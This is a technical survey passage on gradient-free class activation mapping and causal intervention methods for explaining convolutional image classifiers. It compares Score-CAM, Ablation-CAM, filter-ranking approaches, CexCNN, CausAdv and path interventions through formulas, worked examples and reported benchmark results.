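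1. Run the network on the photograph $I$ and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 gives 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph.
3. Rescale the enlarged map $U_k$ so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1, which gives the mask $M_k = (U_k - \min U_k)/(\max U_k - \min U_k)$.
4. Multiply the mask into the photograph. The result, $I \odot M_k$, stays bright where filter $k$ responded strongly and goes dark elsewhere.
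5. Run the network on each masked photograph and record the activation score $S_c(I \odot M_k)$.
6. Turn these scores into weights with a softmax over the feature maps:

$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{\exp\big(S_c(I \odot M_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(S_c(I \odot M_j)\big)}$$

7. Add up the original feature maps with these weights and apply the ReLU.

The procedure resembles RISE, which also sums masks weighted by the scores they produce, but Score-CAM's masks follow the shapes that the filters responded to.

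Steps 5 and 6 follow the algorithm printed in the paper, but the paper's formal definition is different. There the weight is the increase in the network's output over a baseline image $I_0$:

$$\alpha_{ck} = f_c(I \odot M_k) - f_c(I_0)$$

The definition has no softmax over the feature maps. The paper also introduces the output $f_c$ as a probability, while the algorithm uses the activation score. The two versions can produce quite different heatmaps. Suppose three masked photographs have activation scores of 12, 10 and 4, and the baseline has a score of 2. The increases are 10, 8 and 2, so without the softmax the maps get 50, 40 and 10 percent of the total weight. With the softmax, they get 88, 12 and 0.03 percent, and the heatmap is close to the highest-scoring map alone.

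The softmax also makes the choice of baseline irrelevant, because the algorithm subtracts the baseline's score from every map's score, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves a softmax unchanged. Softmax weights are always positive, so no map can count against the class, whereas the definition gives a negative weight to a map whose region scores below the baseline, which darkens the heatmap. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, the ReLU in step 7 therefore has no effect.

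Both versions appear in later work. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes Score-CAM's weights as a softmax over activation scores, and *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* describes them as a difference in confidence from a baseline. Results published as Score-CAM may therefore come from different formulas.

### Ablation-CAM

Ablation-CAM leaves the photograph alone. Desai and Ramaswamy run the network once as it is, to get the activation score $S_c$. They then run it once for each feature map, with every cell of that map set to zero. If $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score under $do(a_k = 0)$, the map's weight is

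$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

If the "husky" score is 10 and falls to 8 without map $k$, the weight is 0.2. If the score instead rises to 11, the weight is −0.1, and the map lowers the heatmap's values wherever the map is active.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) interprets this weight as a slope measured over the whole distance from the map's actual values down to zero, whereas a gradient is the slope at one point, so flat stretches are less of a problem. In the saturated one-input network from earlier, for example, the gradient is zero but the input gets a weight of 1.

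A slope is the drop in score divided by the size of the change in the map. Ablation-CAM instead divides the drop by $S_c$, which is the same for every map. If $S_c$ is positive, this only rescales the heatmap. But $S_c$ can be negative for classes to which the network assigns a low probability. Every weight then changes sign, so maps that support the class darken the heatmap and maps that oppose it brighten it.

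### Before or after the softmax

Wang and colleagues apply a softmax because they compare hundreds of masked photographs, and the overall size of the scores can vary unpredictably between runs. In their example, a photograph contains a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when they used raw activation scores as weights, but highlighted the cat when they applied the softmax.

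Ablation-CAM compares every run with the same intact run, so it needs such rescaling less. The class probability would also be a poor measure of what one map contributes. Removing one map out of hundreds usually changes the score only slightly, and when the network is confident, the probability changes even less. If two classes have activation scores of 10 and 3, and a feature map supplies one of the 10 points, removing that map lowers the activation score by 10 percent but the probability by only 0.16 percent. The probability also depends on the other classes. If "husky" and "wolf" are the only classes and a fur detector adds one point to each, removing it leaves both probabilities unchanged, so a weight computed from probabilities would be zero even though the detector contributes to the husky score.

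Sometimes that is the answer a user wants, because fur is no reason to choose "husky" over "wolf". Cai works this out for Grad-CAM. Let $H_c$ be the heatmap for class $c$ computed from activation scores, before the ReLU. The heatmap computed from the probability is then

$$H_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'}\,\big(H_c - H_{c'}\big)$$

Evidence shared by the likely classes cancels out, leaving the evidence that favours $c$ over its rivals. When $P_c$ is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and the whole map fades. For example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal. To fix this, Cai differentiates the sum of the activation score and the logarithm of the probability. The proof relies on gradients, so it does not apply to Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM, but their users face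 a similar choice between explaining what supports a label and explaining what favours it over the alternatives.

### Average pooling and one linear layer

In a network that ends with global average pooling and a single linear layer, such as ResNet-50, the weights of Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have a simple relation. Write $\bar{a}_k$ for the average of feature map $k$ over its $Z$ cells. Leaving out the constant bias, the activation score is

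$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k, \qquad \bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_r a_k(r)$$

Raising one cell of map $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the average by $\delta/Z$ and the score by $w_{ck}\,\delta/Z$. The gradient is therefore $w_{ck}/Z$ at every cell, and so is its average:

$$\alpha_{ck}^{\text{Grad}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{Z}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues show that these weights equal CAM's apart from the factor $1/Z$, which is the same for every map and disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display.

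For Ablation-CAM, setting map $k$ to zero removes one term from the sum, so $S_c^{(k)} = S_c - w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$ and

$$\alpha_{ck}^{\text{Abl}} = \frac{w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k}{S_c}$$

Ablation-CAM's weight for a map is Grad-CAM's weight multiplied by the map's mean activation, up to constant factors. The mean cannot be negative after a ReLU, so when the score is positive, both methods identify the same maps as supporting or opposing the class. If every map had the same mean, the two methods' heatmaps would be identical after rescaling.

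However, the two formulas can rank the same maps differently. For example, a layer might have two maps of 100 cells each, whose active cells do not overlap. The muzzle detector has a value of 1 in 10 cells and connects to "husky" with a weight of 3. The fur detector has a value of 1 in 60 cells and a weight of 1. The score is $3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Grad-CAM's heatmap shows the muzzle three times as bright as the fur. Ablation-CAM gives the muzzle map a weight of 1/3 and the fur map 2/3, so its heatmap shows the fur twice as bright as the muzzle.

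Both calculations are correct. A muzzle cell contributes more than a fur cell, but the fur map contributes more in total than the muzzle map. In this kind of network, Ablation-CAM's weights add up to 1, and each is one filter's share of the score. Because the method then multiplies that share by the feature map, a map's area counts twice, once through its mean and once through the number of cells it lights up. The weights are therefore easier to interpret as a list of filters than as a heatmap. Dividing the drop in score by $\bar{a}_k$ instead of $S_c$ would recover $w_{ck}$ exactly, and therefore Grad-CAM's heatmap.

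The derivation does not cover VGG16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutions. It also gives no formula for Score-CAM, because a masked photograph has to pass through all the layers again.

### Changing the image or changing the network

Score-CAM intervenes on the input, using the feature maps only to make masks, and measures whether the region where a filter responds is sufficient for the class score. Ablation-CAM intervenes on the network by zeroing a feature map, and measures how much the score depends on that filter's output when all the other feature maps keep their values. Zeroing the map blocks all of its outgoing connections at once, whereas a path intervention can block only some of them.

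The two methods treat the two fur filters from earlier differently. These filters' feature maps rise and fall together, but the filters connect to "husky" with weights of 2 and 0. If their maps have the same shape on a photograph, they produce the same mask, so Score-CAM gives them equal weights, while Ablation-CAM gives the unconnected filter a weight of zero. The error hardly affects Score-CAM's heatmap, because both filters highlight the same fur, but Score-CAM's weights do not measure what each filter contributes. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) makes the related criticism that Score-CAM may emphasise regions that are highly active but irrelevant to the class.

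Ablation-CAM can underweight redundant filters. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, point out that many feature maps in a layer are very similar, so switching one off may barely change the score while the others remain. This is another case of the two-detector problem, which arises when non-linear layers follow the feature maps, as in VGG16. If only average pooling and one linear layer follow, removing a map changes the score by that map's full contribution, however many similar maps there are.

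Li and colleagues therefore switch off each map together with the 5 percent of maps most similar to it. They also measure the score with only that group switched on, and combine the results with Grad-CAM's weights. On VGG16, the insertion score was 0.526 when they switched off single maps, 0.540 when they switched off groups, and 0.553 when they also switched groups on. The deletion score improved from 0.108 to 0.102 and then 0.100. These gains are modest, and every version included gradient weights, so the results do not show how much grouping would help Ablation-CAM alone.

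A heatmap can be wrong even when a filter's effect is measured correctly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 with the weights from the lower part of the last feature maps fixed at zero, so the network could not use the bottom 24 percent of the image. Its top-five accuracy was still 87.0 percent, compared with 90.4 percent without the restriction. They then made images with one object in the part the network could use and another of the same category in the bottom strip.

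A faithful heatmap would be blank in the strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the heatmap's magnitude there (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of its magnitude over the whole image.

| Method | Composites of ImageNet photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

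False attributions occur because one weight applies to the whole feature map. If a filter responds to both dogs, zeroing its map lowers the score because of the visible dog. Ablation-CAM then falsely attributes the score to the hidden dog too, because it applies the same weight there. Score-CAM makes the same mistake, since its mask reveals both dogs and the visible one produces the score. Avoiding gradients does not solve this. HiResCAM, the only method in the table with no false attribution, uses gradients, but it multiplies each cell by that cell's own gradient instead of averaging over the map.

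### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG16 with 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation photographs. For the last column of the table, they used 500 photographs in which the object filled no more than half the image, and measured the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell inside the object's bounding box.

| Method | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) | Heatmap inside the box (%) |
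|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 | 36.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 49.3 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 63.7 |

Score-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.386 against 0.357) and deletion (0.077 against 0.089). Its lead on average drop is much larger, but that test closely resembles Score-CAM's procedure, since both multiply the photograph by a map and record the class score.

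Desai and Ramaswamy reported that Ablation-CAM, too, worked better than Grad-CAM in objective and subjective evaluations. Their experiments also showed that Ablation-CAM distinguishes between classes and that people can use it to judge how much to trust a model.

Average drops vary so much between protocols that figures from separate papers are a poor guide to which method is better. Grad-CAM on VGG16 scored 47.8 percent in Wang and colleagues' test, but 66.42 percent when *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* tested it on all 50,000 validation photographs. A method's lead over Grad-CAM also depends on the protocol. Score-CAM's lead was 16 points in its own paper and 40 points in the larger test, where its average drop was 26.13 percent.

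### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues tested both methods under one protocol, on VGG16 with 2,000 photographs. Ablation-CAM scored slightly better than Score-CAM on both insertion (0.550 versus 0.542) and deletion (0.101 versus 0.106). Grad-CAM was slightly worse than both, with 0.536 on insertion and 0.112 on deletion.

The order reversed in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC07, where a method has to find every labelled class in the image, including classes to which the network gives a low probability. Grad-CAM scored 81.2 percent, Score-CAM 78.5 and Ablation-CAM 58.2. Ablation-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scored 69.5 percent in the original game under slightly different rules. Li and colleagues suggest that when a class has a low score, perturbing the image or the feature maps may not change it enough to produce useful weights. Ablation-CAM's result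 could also be partly due to dividing by a negative activation score, which would invert its heatmap. Wang and colleagues had shown Score-CAM correctly locating a cat to which VGG16 gave a probability of 0.2 percent, but only in one image.

Score-CAM's advantage also depends on the metric. In the test on 50,000 photographs, it had the lowest average drop of any real method on all six networks. But Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM on both ResNeXt networks, by 76.1 to 75.4 and 77.6 to 75.6, on a combined score that also rewards heatmaps for being compact and for staying the same when recomputed on the masked photograph.

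More recent work has weakened the case for average drop. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted geometric shapes onto crowded backgrounds that gave no clue to the label, so they knew which pixels a correct heatmap should highlight. They compared several metrics on heatmaps from ten methods, including Score-CAM, and average drop correlated most weakly with the correct answer. On ordinary photographs, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel got an average drop comparable to those of real methods. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) no longer report the metric in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. Score-CAM's large leads on average drop from 2020 are therefore weaker evidence for the method than its smaller leads on insertion and deletion.

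### Successors

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both need to run the network once for every feature map, so many later variants try to reduce the number of runs. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) clusters the feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers and describes several other approaches, including Ablation-CAM++, which removes maps in recursively formed groups, and ReciproCAM, which perturbs positions in the feature maps instead of whole maps.

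Other variants change what the weights measure. ScoreCAM++ replaces the rescaling in step 3, which stretches a faint feature map to the same 0–1 range as a strong one, with a tanh function to separate high activations from low ones more clearly. Eshghi and colleagues report that this sharply lowered the average drop on VGG-19, though Domeniconi and colleagues found that metric the least reliable. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the activation scores of two similar classes, such as two species of bird, rather than the score of one. Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM each located the distinguishing features of birds more accurately when combined with Finer-CAM.

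*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) introduces SYCAM, a system that automates the design of such methods by searching for a weight formula that does well on a metric the user chooses. A good result on that metric then shows mainly that the search worked, and a separate test is needed to show that the heatmap is faithful.

Recent evidence on how Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compare with newer methods is limited, partly because the two original methods take so long to run. For this reason, Cai left gradient-free methods out of a comparison across twelve networks, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left Score-CAM out of their main comparison.

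## Ranking filters by removing them

Ablation-CAM removes feature maps one at a time but uses the measured effects only to shade a heatmap. The same kind of experiment can also rank filters by how much the network's answers depend on them. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) ranks filters by removing them from a simplified model fitted to the network. *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Debbi, 2021) intervenes on the network itself.

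### A fitted model of the network

Narendra and colleagues wanted to predict how removing a filter would change a network's accuracy. They describe the standard approach as removing the filter, retraining the network and testing it again, which takes a lot of computation. They instead build a structural causal model of the network once and remove filters in that model.

A trained network already comes with exact equations, but these involve every cell of every feature map. Narendra and colleagues wanted one variable per filter, so they reduce each feature map to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values:

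$$n_k = \sqrt{\sum_r a_k(r)^2}$$

A map with the values 3, 4, 0 and 0 has a norm of 5. The norm is zero only when every cell is zero, so setting $n_k$ to zero in the model corresponds to removing filter $k$ from the network.

Each filter's parents in the model are all the filters in the previous layer. A table of probabilities for every combination of parents would be far too large. Even if each parent could only be on or off, a filter with 256 parents would need $2^{256}$ entries, or about $10^{77}$. Narendra and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression for each filter $j$, with a constant $b_j$ and one coefficient for each filter $k$ in the previous layer:

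$$n_j \approx b_j + \sum_k \beta_{jk}\, n_k$$

Before fitting, they zero a random 10 percent of the filters in a layer, record how the later layers respond, and add these runs to the data. This helps with cases like the two fur filters from earlier, whose feature maps rise and fall together. Suppose their norms are always equal, and a filter in the next layer has twice the norm of the first and does not depend on the second. On unaltered runs, coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all fit perfectly. Only runs in which exactly one fur filter is off can distinguish them. If each filter has a 10 percent chance of being off, this happens in 18 percent of the altered runs.

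Narendra and colleagues rank the filters by setting one filter's norm to zero at a time, computing the later layers from the fitted equations for every photograph, and measuring the accuracy. The filters whose removal lowers accuracy the most rank highest. In the first convolutional layer of VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16, filters 15, 11 and 20 were the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 the least.

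### How well the fitted model matches

To check the model, Narendra and colleagues ran their whole dataset through the fitted equations and compared the accuracy with the network's. They did this for three networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the smallest and largest percentage of photographs on which the network and the fitted model could disagree about the label.

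| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted model | Possible disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7 to 34.9 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4 to 46.4 |

Only the VGG19 model comes close to its network, though Narendra and colleagues call these accuracies satisfactory. The ResNet32 model gives a different label than its network does on at least 19.7 percent of the photographs. This may be because ResNets have shortcut connections that skip layers, while the causal model, as the paper describes it, links each layer only to the one before.

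The model fitted to LeNet5 was meant to imitate it, and a good imitation would make the same mistakes. Instead, the fitted model is 12 percentage points more accurate and correctly labels at least 12.4 percent of the photographs that LeNet5 gets wrong, so it must be using the filters differently. Suppose that zeroing a filter lowers the fitted model's accuracy by five points. The photographs it then gets wrong may be ones that LeNet5 never classified correctly, in which case removing the filter from LeNet5 might not lower its accuracy at all.

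Even for VGG19, similar accuracy is weak evidence for the ranking. The network and the model could be right equally often but on different photographs. Even if they agreed on every photograph with all filters in place, they could respond differently when one is removed. A direct test would zero the same filters in VGG19 and compare the drops in accuracy, but the paper does not report one. Such a test needs no retraining, which also weakens the case for fitting a model.

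The errors of the individual regressions are another reason for caution, because a model can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong about particular filters. For VGG19, the mean squared error averaged 0.361 but reached 12.9. For ResNet32, it averaged 3.44 but reached 307.3.

Narendra and colleagues suggest replacing the linear regressions with more flexible ones. That might help, but the norms don't record whether two patterns occur in the same place, and no regression can recover that information. For example, a filter might subtract one feature map from another, cell by cell, and then apply a ReLU. If the maps are (1, 0) and (1, 0), the result is (0, 0), with a norm of 0. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), with a norm of 1. Both input norms are 1 in each case, so no function of them can give both results.

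An even cruder version of the model reduced each feature map to a single bit that recorded whether its norm was below a threshold. The best classifiers predicted these bits for single filters with an average accuracy of 98.7 percent, but the model as a whole did worse than random guessing. Narendra and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in the reduction.

### CexCNN and blame

Debbi's method, CexCNN, avoids a poor fit by measuring each filter's importance on the network itself. It draws on the same theory of actual causation as ReX, but the candidate causes are filters instead of pixels. A filter's responsibility for a decision is again $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ now counts other filters.

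Finding $k$ exactly can take a long search. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, which form 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three. Any practical method has to restrict the combinations it tries.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), introduced this measure together with a second one, blame, which is the responsibility that an agent should expect an action to have, given what the agent knows. If the agent considers several situations $s$ possible, then roughly

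$$\text{blame} = \sum_s P(s) \times \text{responsibility in } s$$

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. None of them knows which rifle it is. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

CexCNN applies the term "blame" to parts of an image. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes how the method weights each filter by its responsibility and projects the weights back onto the image, which gives each region a degree of blame. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) notes that CexCNN relies on CAMs for this visualisation. If the muzzle filter has a responsibility of 1 and a fur filter has 1/2, for instance, the muzzle filter's feature map counts twice as much in the heatmap. The marksmen's blame reflects their uncertainty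 about the rifles, but the network and the photograph are both known, so a region's blame is easier to understand as a weighted sum of filter activity.

Debbi presents this localisation of important features as the paper's main contribution. But a heatmap with one weight per feature map can contain the kind of false attributions that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in Ablation-CAM.

Xuan and colleagues object that responsibility is based on the number of causes and doesn't measure the size of their effects. Suppose removing one filter lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.9 to 0.4, removing another instead lowers it to 0.05, and the label changes both times. Both filters have a responsibility of 1. They also point out that CexCNN tests only whether filters are necessary, not whether they are sufficient.

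### Deleting the filters at the bottom

CexCNN's other use is pruning, which means permanently deleting unimportant parts of a network so that it is smaller and needs less computation. Pruning also tests a ranking, because if the ranking is right, deleting the lowest-ranked filters should reduce accuracy less than deleting the same number at random.

Pruning the network requires combining each filter's responsibility over many photographs and classes, because a filter that contributes nothing to classifying one husky photograph may be essential for recognising goldfish. Filters that seem dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together, if each can compensate for the loss of the others.

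Sankaran, one of Narendra's co-authors, later worked on a method that needs no photographs. In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) feed random noise into the network and measure how much information passes along each connection between neurons. They add up these measurements for each neuron and remove the neurons with the lowest totals. On 24 small networks, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on photographs of house numbers, this generally increased the error less than the methods they compared it with. However, the networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers and no convolutions, and the method worked less well as depth increased, probably because it treats the connections as independent.

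*C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) estimates each neuron's causal effect and uses a statistical test to decide whether to keep it. A test is useful because the effect of removing a neuron varies between photographs, so a small average effect may be due to which photographs were sampled.

### CausAdv's filter test

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, uses a simpler measure than responsibility. The method removes each filter in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and records the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

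$$CI_k = P_c - P_c^{(k)}$$

Here $P_c^{(k)}$ is the probability without filter $k$, and $CI$ stands for "counterfactual information". A filter is causal for the prediction if $CI_k$ is positive and non-causal if it is zero or negative. For one photograph, this is the same experiment as Ablation-CAM's, except that it uses the probability instead of the activation score. If "husky" and "wolf" are the only two classes, a fur detector that supports both equally is non-causal, because removing it doesn't change the probabilities. The size of $CI_k$ is more informative than the label "causal", which applies even to a filter that adds a millionth to the probability.

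Debbi's CausAdv uses these values to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The prototype for each class is the photograph that the network classifies most confidently. CausAdv compares the $CI$ values of a new image with those of the prototypes. On ImageNet with VGG16, it flags an image if the prototype of the predicted class is not among the five prototypes whose values correlate best with the image's.

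This test flagged 66 to 100 percent of the attacked images, depending on the attack, but also 29.8 percent of the unaltered ones. The false alarm rate was 10.1 percent on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and for which Debbi used a fixed correlation threshold. A stricter test on ImageNet checked whether a photograph's top three filters were among the prototype's top ten, and only 1,400 of 6,000 unaltered photographs passed. The most important filters therefore often differ between photographs of the same class.

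The filter values can also change when the network's decision does not. An untargeted PGD attack on CIFAR-10 fooled the network on only 1,049 of 10,000 images, but CausAdv flagged about 70 percent of the 10,000. At least 5,900 of the flagged images had therefore not fooled the network, even though their filter values had changed substantially. This sensitivity helps in detecting tampering but is a concern for explaining decisions.

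The perfect detection rate was for BIM, an attack that alters the image in repeated small steps. On ImageNet, no filter had a positive $CI$ for any of the BIM images, and Debbi concludes that such images lack causal features. Softmax saturation might also explain the result. Suppose the attack puts the wrong class's activation score 30 points above all the others, and one filter supplies 3 of those points. With or without that filter, the probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Every filter could then have a $CI$ of zero even if some contributed to the score. Repeating the test with activation scores instead of probabilities would show which explanation is right.

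### What a ranking adds to a heatmap

Narendra and colleagues argue that saliency maps establish only a correlation and cannot predict what would happen if part of the image were hidden. They were criticizing CAM and Grad-CAM, and the objection does not apply to RISE or ReX, which hide parts of the image and measure the effect. Their argument that a heatmap does not show the effect of removing a filter applies more generally. Ranking filters by removing them from the network measures that effect directly.

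A ranking can also separate filters that respond to the same region, such as the two fur filters with weights of 2 and 0. Filter 15 has the same weights for every photograph, so its effects can be averaged over a class or compared between classes. Heatmaps are harder to average because the husky's muzzle is in a different place in each photograph.

A list of filter numbers is hard to interpret. Xuan et al. call the ranking by Narendra et al. less intuitive than a saliency map because it has no visualisation. To find out what filter 15 detects, a user still has to look at the images or regions that activate it. A ranking by overall accuracy also does not show which classes depend on a filter, and a filter that matters only for huskies may rank near the bottom.

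Removing a filter also removes all its outgoing connections, so the drop in accuracy combines their effects. A ranking based on this drop therefore does not show how each filter affects the answer. Two filters with equal drops may work through different parts of the network, and some of a filter's connections may support the correct class while others work against it. Separating these effects requires cutting the connections individually.

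## Cutting weights along paths

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervene on connections instead of whole filters. For a chosen class, they cut only the weights that carry a node's signal to the parts of the next layer that already matter to that class. They call this a path intervention. It produces a graph of the important nodes in every layer, where a node is a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a fully connected one. By contrast, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, collapse the hidden layers and attribute the output to the inputs alone.

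### From the output layer down

For the class "husky", the method starts at the output and works backwards, using a set of husky photographs:

1. Take a node $j$ in the last hidden layer and multiply the weight $w_j$ that connects it to the "husky" output by a factor $\beta$. A value of 0, the default, cuts the connection, and a value of 0.5 halves it.
2. Run the network on each photograph $x$ and record the change in the activation score, which is the treatment effect:

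$$TE_j(x) = S_c\big(x \mid do(w_j \to \beta w_j)\big) - S_c(x)$$

3. Use a two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level to decide whether the average effect over the photographs differs from zero.
4. If the average is significantly negative, the node is critical, because the score falls without it. If it is significantly positive, the node is harmful. Otherwise it is neutral.
5. Move down one layer. For each node there, cut all its connections to the critical nodes at the same time, leave its other connections alone, and repeat the test. Continue down to the first layer.

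The t-test divides the average effect by its standard error, $t = \overline{TE}/(s/\sqrt{n})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effects and $n$ is the number of photographs. For example, a filter with effects of −1.8, −2.2, −2.0 and −2.0 on four photographs has a $t$ of about −24. This is beyond the threshold of ±3.18 for four photographs, so the filter is critical. A filter with effects of −1.0, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.6 has a $t$ of 0.2 and is neutral, even though cutting its paths changes the score by more than a point on one photograph. The graph therefore describes the class on average and can omit a filter that strongly affects the score on individual photographs.

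The method also uses activation scores, so a fur detector that supports "husky" and "wolf" equally can be critical for both.

In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues show the graphs for the digits 3 and 8 in LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The table gives the number of critical nodes in each layer.

| Layer | Nodes | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Critical for both |
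|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second convolutional | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First fully connected | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Second fully connected | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 |

Every convolutional filter that is critical for the digit 8 is also critical for the digit 3. The critical nodes for the two digits are mostly different only in the fully connected layers.

For three larger networks, the researchers save computation by skipping the 10 percent of weights in each layer whose norm is closest to the layer's mean. They argue that these weights are probably similar to one another. But two filters can have the same norm and detect different patterns, so this step could leave an important filter untested.

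### When cutting weights equals zeroing a feature map

Before its activation function, node $i$ in the next layer computes

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij} * a_j$$

where $*$ stands for convolution and $b_i$ is the bias. The term $w_{ij} * a_j$ is zero if either the weights or the feature map is zero. If node $j$ has no other route to the output, cutting all its outgoing weights therefore has exactly the same effect as setting its feature map to zero, which is what Ablation-CAM does. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, cutting the last weight lowers the class score by $w_{cj}\,\bar{a}_j$. This is the numerator of Ablation-CAM's weight for that map. The remaining difference is that Ablation-CAM uses the drop on one photograph, while Ahmad and colleagues average over a class.

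In a network with skip connections, cutting a feature map's weights into the next convolution no longer has the same effect as zeroing the map. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so a feature map at the end of one block reaches later layers both through the next convolution and through the shortcut. If the map contributes 2 points to the "husky" score through the convolution and 3 through the shortcut, zeroing the map lowers the score by 5, but cutting its weights into the convolution lowers it by only 2. All four networks that Ahmad and colleagues test on ImageNet have such shortcuts, but they don't mention them in their published algorithm, which steps from each layer to the one before it.

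The choice of targets can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a filter feeds two nodes in the next layer. It adds 2 to node A, which raises the "husky" score by 2, and 3 to node B, which lowers the score by 3. Zeroing the filter's feature map removes both contributions and raises the score by 1, so the filter looks harmful. A path intervention cuts only the connection to A, because B is not critical, and the score falls by 2, so the same filter counts as critical. The path intervention measures the filter's support for the critical nodes, while zeroing the feature map measures its total effect on the score. Deleting every critical filter is therefore not guaranteed to lower the score.

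Which side of the node one cuts also matters. Zeroing a filter's incoming weights but leaving its bias at 0.5 gives a feature map with the value 0.5 in every cell. Batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each channel by its average and spread in the training data, can have a similar effect. If a channel's training average was −2 and its spread 1, an input of zero comes out as 2 everywhere, assuming no further scaling or shift. The next layer then receives input as if the filter's pattern were present across the whole image, so the experiment is very different from removing the filter.

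### Reading a heatmap off the graph

To turn the graph into a heatmap, Ahmad and colleagues compute a map for each critical node $i$ from its $J$ critical parents in the layer below:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij} * a_j$$

This is the node's usual sum, without the bias and the non-critical parents, divided by $J$. They enlarge the maps to the size of the photograph. For comparisons with other methods, they combine the maps of all critical nodes in the last convolutional layer, but they can also show the strongest nodes separately. When ResNet18 labelled one photograph of a white wolf "malamute", the maps of the top two nodes highlighted the head and the body.

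The formula ignores the size of the treatment effects, so once two nodes pass the test, an effect of −0.01 counts as much as one of −2. It also ignores what later layers do with node $i$, so these heatmaps can contain the same kind of false attribution that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

The class affects the heatmap only through the list of critical nodes. In LeNet, the digits 3 and 8 have the same three critical nodes in the first layer, and the four second-layer nodes for 8 are also critical for 3. For any image, the four maps that explain "8" are therefore identical to four of the eight maps that explain "3". Most of the differences revealed by the interventions between the two digits were in the fully connected layers, which have no spatial layout to draw as a heatmap.

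### Varying β and varying the photographs

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the graph depends on how strongly they weaken a path. They ran the method 1,000 times on each of four networks, drawing $\beta$ at random from a narrow range whose center moved from 0.01 to 0.5. Of the nodes that appeared in at least one run, 98 to 100 percent appeared in every run. The researchers conclude that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy.

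In the last hidden layer, however, this result follows from algebra. Multiplying a weight $w_{cj}$ by $\beta$ changes the class score by $(\beta - 1)\,w_{cj}\,a_j(x)$, where $a_j(x)$ is the node's activation (or its average over cells, if pooling comes first). The factor $(\beta - 1)$ scales the average effect and its standard error equally, so the size of $t$ is the same for every $\beta$ below 1. A node that passes the test at one such $\beta$ must therefore pass at all of them, even if it passed by chance.

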